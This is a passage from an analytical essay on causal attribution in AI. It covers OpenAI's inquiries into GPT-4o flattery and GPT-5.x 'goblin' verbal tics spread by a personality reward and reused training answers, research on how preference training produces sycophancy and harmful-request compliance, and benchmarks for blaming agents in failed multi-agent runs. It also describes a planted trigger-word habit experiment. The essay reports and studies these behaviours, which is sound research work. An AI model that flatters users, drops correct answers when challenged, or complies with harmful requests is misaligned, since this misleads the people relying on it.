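OpenAI normally tests adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept those single-change versions, it could test them for sycophancy without further training, but it would still need versions with two changes.

### Goblins in the Nerdy personality

The second investigation began with users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT after the model's launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that the words were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

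This personality had its own system prompt, which instructed the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. It also had its own reward signal, which OpenAI used during training to encourage the Nerdy style and applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt.

Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions. If 10,000 responses contained 300 mentions, about 200 would be in the 250 Nerdy responses, or 0.8 per response. The other 100 would be spread over 9,750 responses, or about 0.01 per response. The rate is therefore about 78 times as high in Nerdy responses, whatever the total number of mentions.

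OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly, which is a good argument against a trend as the whole explanation. But the clustering cannot show that the reward was the cause, because the prompt was used in the same responses. The prompt's request for playful language might produce goblins even in a model that had never received the reward. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

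Clustering also depends on which cause is rarer, as it did with the straw and the bad wiring. All users share the same model and any habit it learned in training, but only 2.5 percent of responses have the Nerdy prompt. Mentions that require both the habit and the prompt will therefore cluster around the prompt. A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt cannot have been necessary for all of them.

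The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* called the training of the Nerdy personality "the culprit" and said Nerdy "drove" 66.7 percent of the mentions. That percentage shows where the mentions occurred, but not what caused them.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The withdrawal removed the personality's prompt but left the model's weights unchanged. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions only as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The fall is therefore evidence that the prompt mattered, but not that the reward did.

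### The reward and its spread

OpenAI got better evidence about the reward by auditing answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers containing those words higher. A difference in users' questions cannot explain this, because the task was the same.

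The reward may have favoured answers with goblins because they were more playful in other ways. Training could still have reinforced the word, because reinforcement learning also reinforces incidental features of high-scoring answers. OpenAI could test whether the word itself raised the score by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the answer again. The company did not publish the size of the score difference, so outsiders cannot estimate how strongly the reward encouraged the habit.

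OpenAI also had to explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

Whether the prompt and the training interact depends on whether the increase in mentions is measured as a proportion or as a difference. Suppose training raises mentions from 50 to 150 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, and from 1 to 3 without it. Both rates triple, so there is no interaction when the increase is measured as a proportion. But training adds 100 mentions per 10,000 answers with the prompt and only 2 without it, which is a strong interaction when the increase is measured as a difference.

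A common cause would also produce parallel growth, as with the factory hooters in Manchester and London. If some other reward or batch of data had encouraged creature words everywhere, both rates would have risen without any transfer. Transfer still seems more likely, because the audit had already found a reward that favoured these words. OpenAI would have to train a model without that reward to confirm that transfer occurred.

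### When the habit feeds itself

OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can create a feedback loop. A reward makes mentions of goblins more common, some answers with goblins enter the training data, and a model trained on those data mentions goblins more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

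A simple formula shows why such a loop can continue without the original reward. Let g be the number of goblin mentions per 10,000 answers in one model and g′ the number in the next:

g′ = ag + r

In this equation, r is the number of mentions the reward adds, and a is the number of mentions in the next model that each mention in the current model causes through reused answers. Suppose g has reached 30 and the company removes the reward, so r = 0. If a is 0.5, the next two models have 15 and 7.5 mentions. If a is 1, the number stays at 30. If a is 1.2, it rises to 36 and then to about 43. Filtering goblins out of the reused answers lowers a, so it can stop growth that would continue after the reward is removed.

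The but-for test must therefore specify when the reward is removed. The habit might never have developed if the company had never used the reward, but it may continue even if the company removes the reward now. In that case, the reward can still be a cause of today's goblins.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. The reused answers could plausibly explain why the habit persisted after the personality was withdrawn. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified the reward as a problem, and the company does not say whether that training still included the reward. The reward, the reused answers or both could have produced the increase.

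OpenAI has since removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the data. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless clearly relevant. These precautions are sensible, but if later models stop mentioning goblins, nobody will know which change was responsible.

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cause | Several changes combined, including a reward from user ratings | The Nerdy reward, then reused answers |
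| Published check of what the reward favoured | None | Creature words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| Published measurements during training | None | Similar growth with and without the prompt |
| Published retraining without the suspect | None | None |
| What the evidence supports | At least one cause was in the update | The reward was probably a cause, of unknown size |

### Retraining without one component

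To test the Nerdy reward directly, OpenAI would train two models from the same starting point with the same data and settings, but leave the reward out of one. It would then count how often each model mentioned goblins, with and without the Nerdy prompt. This would separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompt and show how they interact. If the answers reused for fine-tuning came from models trained with the reward, OpenAI would also have to regenerate them using a model trained without it. Otherwise the model without the reward would still pick up the goblin habit from its data.

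Researchers use the same idea to study training data. *GUDA* (2026) compares an image generator trained on all the data with one trained on everything except a chosen group.

Retraining is expensive. Testing every combination of three changes in the flattering update would take 24 training runs, with three runs for each of the eight combinations. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied only one harmful behaviour in depth, partly because each test required repeating a whole stage of training.

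The repeated runs are necessary because training is partly random. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by rewarding it for using the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model was meant to produce this word whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". Three runs with identical settings but different random seeds produced it on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. If one of those runs had left out a suspected cause, an engineer could easily have mistaken a chance difference for the effect of removing it.

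Retraining did identify the planted cause in an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment. Removing the rewarded answers reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. But the rewards could strengthen the habit only after a short round of supervised training on ten examples, so the examples and the rewards were joint causes. The goblin reward likewise needed a model that already mentioned goblins occasionally, since reinforcement learning can only reward words that the model produces.

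Nautiyal also tested methods that need less computation and use gradients, the calculations that determine how each training step changes the weights. These methods picked out the steps containing rewarded answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone worked about as well, even though it used no information about the habit. The methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned a lot, whether or not it was learning the habit. This is one researcher's work on one small model, but it is a good reason for other studies to include ranking by gradient size as a control.

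Even a perfect set of retraining runs may not show exactly what an investigator wants to know. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) points out that retraining usually measures what would happen on average, which is not the only way to explain a particular trained model. If leaving out the Nerdy reward prevented goblins in seven runs out of ten, that would be strong evidence about the training recipe but weaker evidence about GPT-5.4.

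### Estimating the effect of a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, introduce the term "accountability attribution" for tracing a model's behaviour to stages of its development. They define the effect of a stage S as

effect of S = γ(final model) − γ(model trained without the updates in S)

where γ measures performance on some input, such as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Their method estimates this difference without retraining. It takes the change that each training step made to the weights, calculates how later steps would have amplified or reduced it, and adds up the results for all the steps in the stage.

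They checked the estimates by skipping stages and retraining. The correlations between the estimated and real effects of the three stages were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for a model that detects toxic comments, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for one that classifies photographs of faces. A high correlation means the method can identify the test examples a stage affected most, but the estimated sizes could still be wrong, because estimates exactly half as large as the real effects would have a correlation of 1.

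The method handles interactions especially poorly because its estimate for skipping two stages is always the sum of the two separate estimates. If a behaviour needs both stages, skipping either one removes all of it, so adding the two effects counts it twice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may not be good enough when such higher-order effects are large. Their upper bound on the error also grows rapidly with the number of later steps, so early stages are the hardest to assess. Whether the method works for very large models is still unknown.

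An experiment can instead vary pretraining and fine-tuning together. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, so the researchers concluded that pretraining was the main cause.

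This ranking has the same limitation as the variance shares for corn, since it depends on how much the two pretrained models differed and how much the two datasets did. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers several components. A second comparison, between Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, supported the same conclusion. The four combinations could also show whether switching datasets changes one model more than the other, an interaction that a ranking of the two stages leaves out.

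Sometimes a study's main finding is that the effect of one training stage depends on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such study, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed entirely in Llama models, because Qwen had received reasoning-heavy data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning could reliably extend a skill to new contexts only if the model had seen enough of those contexts in pretraining. These studies concern useful abilities, but unwanted habits could depend on two stages in the same way.

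### Concentrated and diffuse causes in the data

Many developers add a stage of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Xiao and Aranguri found that this stage made the open model OLMo 2 7B more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model complied with almost none of these requests before preference training and with 7.6 percent of them afterwards.

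The researchers compared the model's internal activity during the bad behaviour with its activity on each of 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by similarity. Many of the top pairs had a harmful answer mistakenly labelled as the preferred one. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced compliance by 63 percent, to 2.9 percent, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.7 percent, so the choice of pairs mattered. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing them reduced compliance by 78 percent.

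These percentages are preventable fractions, and they do not imply that the other data contributed the remaining 37 percent. With a gradient-based ranking, removing 12,000 pairs reduced compliance to 3.1 percent, but removing 30,000 reduced it only to 5.8 percent. The difference could be partly due to chance, because the published margins of error cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs.

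The same method failed on flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. OLMo 3 7B did so 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs did not help, and the researchers found no pairs that openly rewarded giving in.

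They traced the effect to the models that had written the answers. In about half of the data, all the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and all the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. A model trained on these pairs gave in 35 percent of the time, while one trained with the "preferred" and "rejected" labels swapped gave in 0.6 percent of the time. The prompts and answers were identical in both versions, so this is unusually clear evidence that the labels caused the difference.

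About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so developers could discard over 70 percent of the data without weakening the effect. The effect was overdetermined, so no single pair passes the but-for test, and neither do most large groups of pairs, although the dataset as a whole does. The full effect also depended on the training method. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers alone, flattery rose by less than half as much, so the rest of the increase required the contrast with the rejected answers.

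### Which stage produces flattery?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about preference training. They tested three families of open models, including the same OLMo 3 7B, on three flattery benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' scores before preference training were already at least 92 percent of their scores after it.

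The two studies measured different things. On the benchmark most like Blank's, in which users dispute a correct answer, Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's score rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Their simulated users made increasingly elaborate arguments, ending with citations, whereas Blank's issued short challenges such as "Are you sure?" The model may already have given in to elaborate arguments before preference training, and learned during it to give in to short challenges too.

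The studies agree more closely about another model, Tülu 3. Both found that its original preference training slightly reduced this kind of flattery. But when Blank and colleagues repeated that training with answers from the two Qwen models, flattery more than doubled. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on the data.

Yang and colleagues compared existing versions of each model without retraining any. Their 92 percent describes how much flattery was present before preference training, not how much of the final amount the earlier stages were responsible for. Preference training might have produced just as much flattery in a model that started with less. They also note that supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. That is a good reason to examine supervised fine-tuning, but the two stages use examples differently,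 so the number of examples is a poor measure of how much each contributed.

The stages are also less separate than they look. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training. Flattery from that stage could have entered the open models through supervised fine-tuning, much as goblins entered GPT-5.5's data. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the detailed training recipes for those models are not public.

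## Failed runs of language-model agents: naming one agent and one step

A run by a team of AI agents leaves a log with clear divisions, unlike training, whose stages blur into one another. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools, and the agents take turns. One may plan the work, another search the web and a third write code. When the team gives a wrong answer, its developers read the log to find out why. There may be no error message to start from, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

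Researchers are trying to automate this work, which they call failure attribution. A program receives the log of a failed run and has to name the agent responsible and the step where that agent went wrong, on the assumption that there is only one of each.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used test for such programs. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent built 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and some have 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks for AI assistants.

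The benchmark's target is the decisive error. A mistake by one agent at one step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that mistake corrected. This is the but-for test applied to one step. Zhang and colleagues recognise that several mistakes in a run may pass the test, in which case they treat the earliest as the principal cause.

Choosing the earliest but-for cause is a form of causal selection, since coming first does not make it more of a cause than the others. The definition also selects before the test begins by limiting the candidates to mistakes, which excludes reasonable steps that were also necessary for the failure.

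Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. They judged what a correction would have achieved but did not rerun the systems to check.

The annotators' written guideline also differs from the formal definition. They had to choose an agent first and, if several had made mistakes, pick the one that made "the most serious mistake". They had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Suppose a planner makes a minor mistake at step 2, a programmer makes a serious one at step 9, and correcting either mistake alone would have made the run succeed. The definition selects the planner, but the guideline selects the programmer. A program that follows the definition perfectly could therefore fail to match some of the benchmark's labels.

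### What the scores mean

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, as the judge:

- **All at once:** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers mistaken.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. This resembles delta debugging, except that nobody runs anything.

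They tried each method on both kinds of system, with and without telling the judge the correct answer to the question. The averages over these four settings are:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's best scores, 53.5 percent for agents and 14.2 percent for steps, are accurate but come from two different methods. The step score is only slightly better than chance. Both scores are averages that give the 58 long logs the same weight as the 126 short ones, which hides the difference between the two groups. The step-by-step method found the labelled step in 15 to 26 percent of the short logs but only 7 to 9 percent of the long ones.

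Near misses were more common. In the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method chose a step within five steps of the labeled one 43 percent of the time, which could save a developer a lot of reading in a log of 100 steps.

The prompts for the three methods also ask different questions. The step-by-step prompt asks whether the latest step contains an error that could hinder the work, so the method can stop at an early error that another agent later corrected. The binary search prompt asks for the most critical mistake. The all-at-once prompt asks which agent was directly responsible and when that agent first made a mistake. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable answers to the question the model was given.

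### The last chance to recover

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use another rule. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs by three systems: CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Who&When records mainly what the agents wrote, while TraceElephant also records what each agent saw before it acted. Without these inputs and the description of the system, one of their methods identified the correct step in 17 percent of runs, down from 30 percent.

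Under one proposed rule, the decisive step is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation of the run fails, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible. In the proposal's example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors lets it through. The verifier is responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then.

It is hard to say which continuations are feasible. An agent might happen to notice an old mistake at almost any point before the team submits its answer. If we counted every such lucky recovery as feasible, the rule would often select one of the last steps. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting a chance to recover when a later agent's role is to check and correct the work. This is a sensible way to apply the rule, but the label then depends partly on what an agent was supposed to do, as did the students'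 judgements about the professor who took a pen.

The rule has the opposite problem when a question cannot be answered with the available tools. Every continuation fails from the start, so the rule selects the first agent to act, even if that agent made no mistake, whereas the Who&When definition would select nobody.

### One log with two errors

Suppose a team of agents has to report how many people visited a museum in 2024. At step 3, agent A finds the right web page but copies the figure for 2023. At step 7, agent B, whose job is to check figures against their sources, approves it. The team submits the wrong number at step 8.

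The run would have succeeded if A had copied the right figure, or if B had noticed the error and sent A back to the page. Both mistakes are decisive under the Who&When definition, and A's came first, so the first rule selects A at step 3. The run could still recover after step 3, because B had yet to check the figure, but not after step 7, so the second rule selects B at step 7.

The two rules give different labels for the same events, so further study of the log would not settle which rule is right. A's error and B's oversight were joint causes, like the short circuit and the absence of a sprinkler.

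A failure is overdetermined when either error alone is enough to cause it, as with the two merging fires. Suppose the team has to email a report to one client and nobody else, and save the correct total in a spreadsheet. At step 3, A emails the report to the wrong client, and nobody can unsend it. At step 7, B saves the wrong total for an unrelated reason.

The second rule names A at step 3, because after the email no continuation could succeed. The result of the first rule depends on what we assume about the steps that follow a correction:

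| Assumption about later steps | Correct step 3 only | Correct step 7 only | First rule names |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay as logged | Fails, because the total is wrong | Fails, because of the email | Nobody |
| The agents run them again | Succeeds if B gets the total right this time | Fails, because of the email | A in some reruns, nobody in others |
| Someone corrects them too | Succeeds | Fails, because of the email | A |

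Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the correction "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which seems to be the third assumption. Under that assumption, correcting step 3 also corrects every later step, so the analysis leaves out B's independent mistake. A developer who then repairs only A could see the next run fail too.

Keeping the later steps as logged does not work well either. In the museum example, B's objection at step 7 would achieve nothing, because the old figure would still be submitted at step 8. Agents respond to what other agents do, so a realistic test has to rerun the later steps.

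Rerunning the agents after a correction can give a different outcome each time. If B gets the total wrong in 30 percent of its attempts, correcting step 3 makes 70 percent of reruns succeed. The original definition gives each correction a value of 0 or 1, so it does not specify how often a correction must work for the mistake to count as decisive.

### How later work handles several errors

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which a failed run may have several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps and types of error. But to locate a fault, its model returns only the highest-scoring agent and the highest-scoring step. It chooses the two separately, so the chosen agent may not have taken the chosen step.

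Programs can give several answers on another benchmark, Aegis-Bench, which has labels for agents and types of error but not for steps. The score is F1, which falls when a program misses a fault or reports one that isn't in the labels. ASCon scored 86.5 out of 100 for finding the faulty agents, but only 31.8 when it also had to match each agent with the right type of error.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that several pairs of agent and step may meet the Who&When criterion, and they look for the earliest, as the benchmark requires. Their method, EMFA, starts from the wrong answer and traces the information in it back through the log. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It selects at most four candidates from these results, and a language model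 judges, without rerunning the system, whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed.

Here are EMFA's results on Who&When, beside the best 2025 score in each column. None of the judges knew the correct answers.

| | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three 2025 methods | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

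EMFA identifies the labelled agent in 69 percent of all 184 logs and the labelled step in 45 percent. Jiang and colleagues almost matched this by giving ASCon's predictions to a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then scored 67 and 43 percent. Without those predictions, it scored 59 and 22 percent.

EMFA used GPT-4o, as the 2025 tests did, so its improvement comes mainly from the method. Part of that method is a set of rules for choosing between candidates when repairing any of them seems likely to work. For instance, the rules distinguish the agent that wrote a bad plan from the agent that carried it out. A program that must give only one answer needs such rules, but they can also raise its score by making its choices more like the annotators', even if it is no better at identifying what caused the failure. Liao and colleagues measured the effect of removing other parts of the method but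 kept this final stage fixed, so its contribution is unknown.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) abandons the single label. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had induced the failure in each of 289 logs, without being asked to reach a consensus. Like the doctors who reviewed hospital deaths, they often disagreed about the same record. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent and one marked 56.1 percent. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, there was about a 48 percent chance that a given colleague had marked it too.

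Some of the disagreement was about strategy. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first and consider writing code a mistake, while another might find the code a reasonable start. MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and compares this ranking with a model's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

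In and colleagues go too far in concluding that the benchmarks, and not the models' limitations, explain the low scores in earlier work. A ranking can earn partial credit where a single wrong answer earns none, so the two kinds of score are not comparable, and a score of 0.44 is still far from perfect.

Disagreement between experts is also a different problem from joint causation. In the museum log, three experts could agree on every fact and all mark both steps. In another log, all three might mark the same conspicuous mistake even if the run would have failed anyway. The number of experts who mark a mistake shows how obvious it looks, but is only indirect evidence that it was a cause.

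A shared rule may help people agree. Chen and colleagues' annotators all applied one stated definition, and before any discussion their agreement was 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The MP-Bench experts, by contrast, received no guidance about perspective. The two studies also used different logs and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

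### Changing a step and running it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log is not enough to show that something in an agent's history caused its failure. They want evidence from a rerun that begins at the same point and changes only that part of the history. Otherwise, the suspected cause may be something that often accompanies failure without causing it. They cite MAST, a catalogue of failure types in which Cemri and colleagues report that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs".

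Several methods already test attributions in some form. *DoVer* (2025) returns to a saved point in the failed run, edits a message from the orchestrator (the agent that plans and assigns the work), and lets the system continue. Its tests rescued some failed runs and verified or refuted most of the attributions. Because it edits only the orchestrator's messages, it cannot repair a failure caused by an agent lacking the right tool.

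If the orchestrator in the museum example had told A, "Use the figure in the 2024 column," A would probably have copied the right number. This rescue shows that a clearer message would have prevented the failure, but not that the original message was a mistake or that A's error played no part.

A failed agent can also succeed on a rerun by chance. If 20 percent of failed runs succeed on a second attempt without any change, and 30 percent succeed after a correction, the correction accounts for only 10 percentage points. Testers therefore need to compare corrected reruns with unchanged ones. REFLECT, by Lin and colleagues, inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and reruns the agent. It also tries placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which helps to separate the effect of the repair from that of any interruption. Causal Agent Replay, by Shah, keeps the actions before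 a chosen step fixed, changes that step and runs the rest repeatedly to estimate how often the outcome changes. This method suits systems that behave randomly, but so far Shah has validated it only on two artificial models.

The benefits of reruns vary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that CDC-MAS, a method by Ma and colleagues, identified the step annotators had labelled in 36.2 percent of cases, compared with under 15 percent for earlier methods. Fixes based on its attributions, which the researchers checked counterfactually, improved task success by an average of 22.4 percent. The task-success figure is more useful to a developer, because a fix can work even when the attribution behind it doesn't match an annotator's label.

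Chen and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They had a model propose up to three suspected steps, changed the input to each and observed only the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, or by about six logs out of 220. They kept the reruns short partly because longer ones introduce more random variation. They also found that many failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not rescue the run. Three steps can show whether an agent's behaviour improves, but not whether the whole run would have succeeded. The reruns therefore do not test whether failure had become inevitable at the suspected step, which is what their labels are meant to identify.

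Labels can also be made by planting errors. Who&When Pro, by Liu and colleagues, replays the beginning of a recorded run, inserts one error and lets the run continue. This has produced 12,326 labels without anyone having to guess where the error was. These failures may be easier to diagnose than natural ones because each has only one planted error. Other labels are still possible, because if a verifier could have caught the planted error but did not, missing it was also a but-for cause of the failure.

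All these methods assume that a rerun begins in the same state the original run had reached at that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They chose actions with a fixed set of instructions instead of a language model, to exclude variation from the model. They restored each state, changed nothing, and compared what happened next with the original run. The rerun differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

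A computer usually takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence. The saved states did not record how far along that sequence the run had got, so the restored runs had different tool failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

An engineer could easily have missed this problem, because five copies restored from the same state all started from the same wrong position and so always matched one another. The final scores never differed, so comparing only success and failure would not have revealed it. In a real investigation, a difference like this could make a correction look effective when the tools had just failed less often, much as the electrician's switched-off heater made the short circuit look like the cause of the fire. None of the rerun methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports how closely its restored runs match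 the originals.

### One label or a record of causes

A single label gives a developer a place to start, and researchers can score it without deciding how much credit a partly correct list deserves. Labels can also be useful in aggregate. The 2025 methods were unreliable on individual logs, but all three attributed the most failures in Magentic-One to the web-browsing agent, as did the annotators, which is a good reason to examine that agent first.

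However, such totals depend on the rule behind the labels. If every failed run resembled the museum log, the totals would attribute every failure to A under the first rule and to B under the second. Fixing either agent would prevent every failure, so the totals would not help the developer choose which one to fix. Improving B may be better, because a good checker also protects against other errors, just as a sprinkler protects against fires with other causes.

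Naming an agent also does not identify which of its components needs repair. All the agents in the CaptainAgent systems used GPT-4o, so comparing them puts the shared model in the causal field. B's oversight may depend on how the harness presents A's figure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues showed models the same wrong claim under different labels. The rate of explicit correction was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from the model's own earlier reasoning. The harness's label for a message could therefore be another joint cause, but neither rule can select it because it is not a step.

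The choice of rule can also distort accuracy scores. Suppose that 50 of 100 failed runs have one decisive error and the other 50 resemble the museum log. An investigator who knows every cause and always reports the earliest scores 100 percent on a benchmark that uses the first rule. Another who knows just as much but reports the last chance to recover scores 50 percent, so the lower score does not measure how well the investigator understood the failures.

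Convention probably does not explain all the low scores. In 2025, every method's step accuracy fell close to zero on the longest logs, where models also have difficulty finding details. But neither benchmark separates this difficulty from the effect of convention, because each gives credit for only one step.

A benchmark could separate them by recording the effect of each correction. A log of 130 steps has 8,515 possible corrections of one or two steps, far too many to rerun repeatedly. With four suspected steps, as in EMFA, there are only four single corrections and six pairs. Running each of these 20 times, plus 20 unedited reruns for comparison, would take 220 runs per log. Researchers could then apply whichever selection rule they wanted, and the pairs would reveal redundant errors, such as the wrong email and the wrong total, that single corrections can miss.
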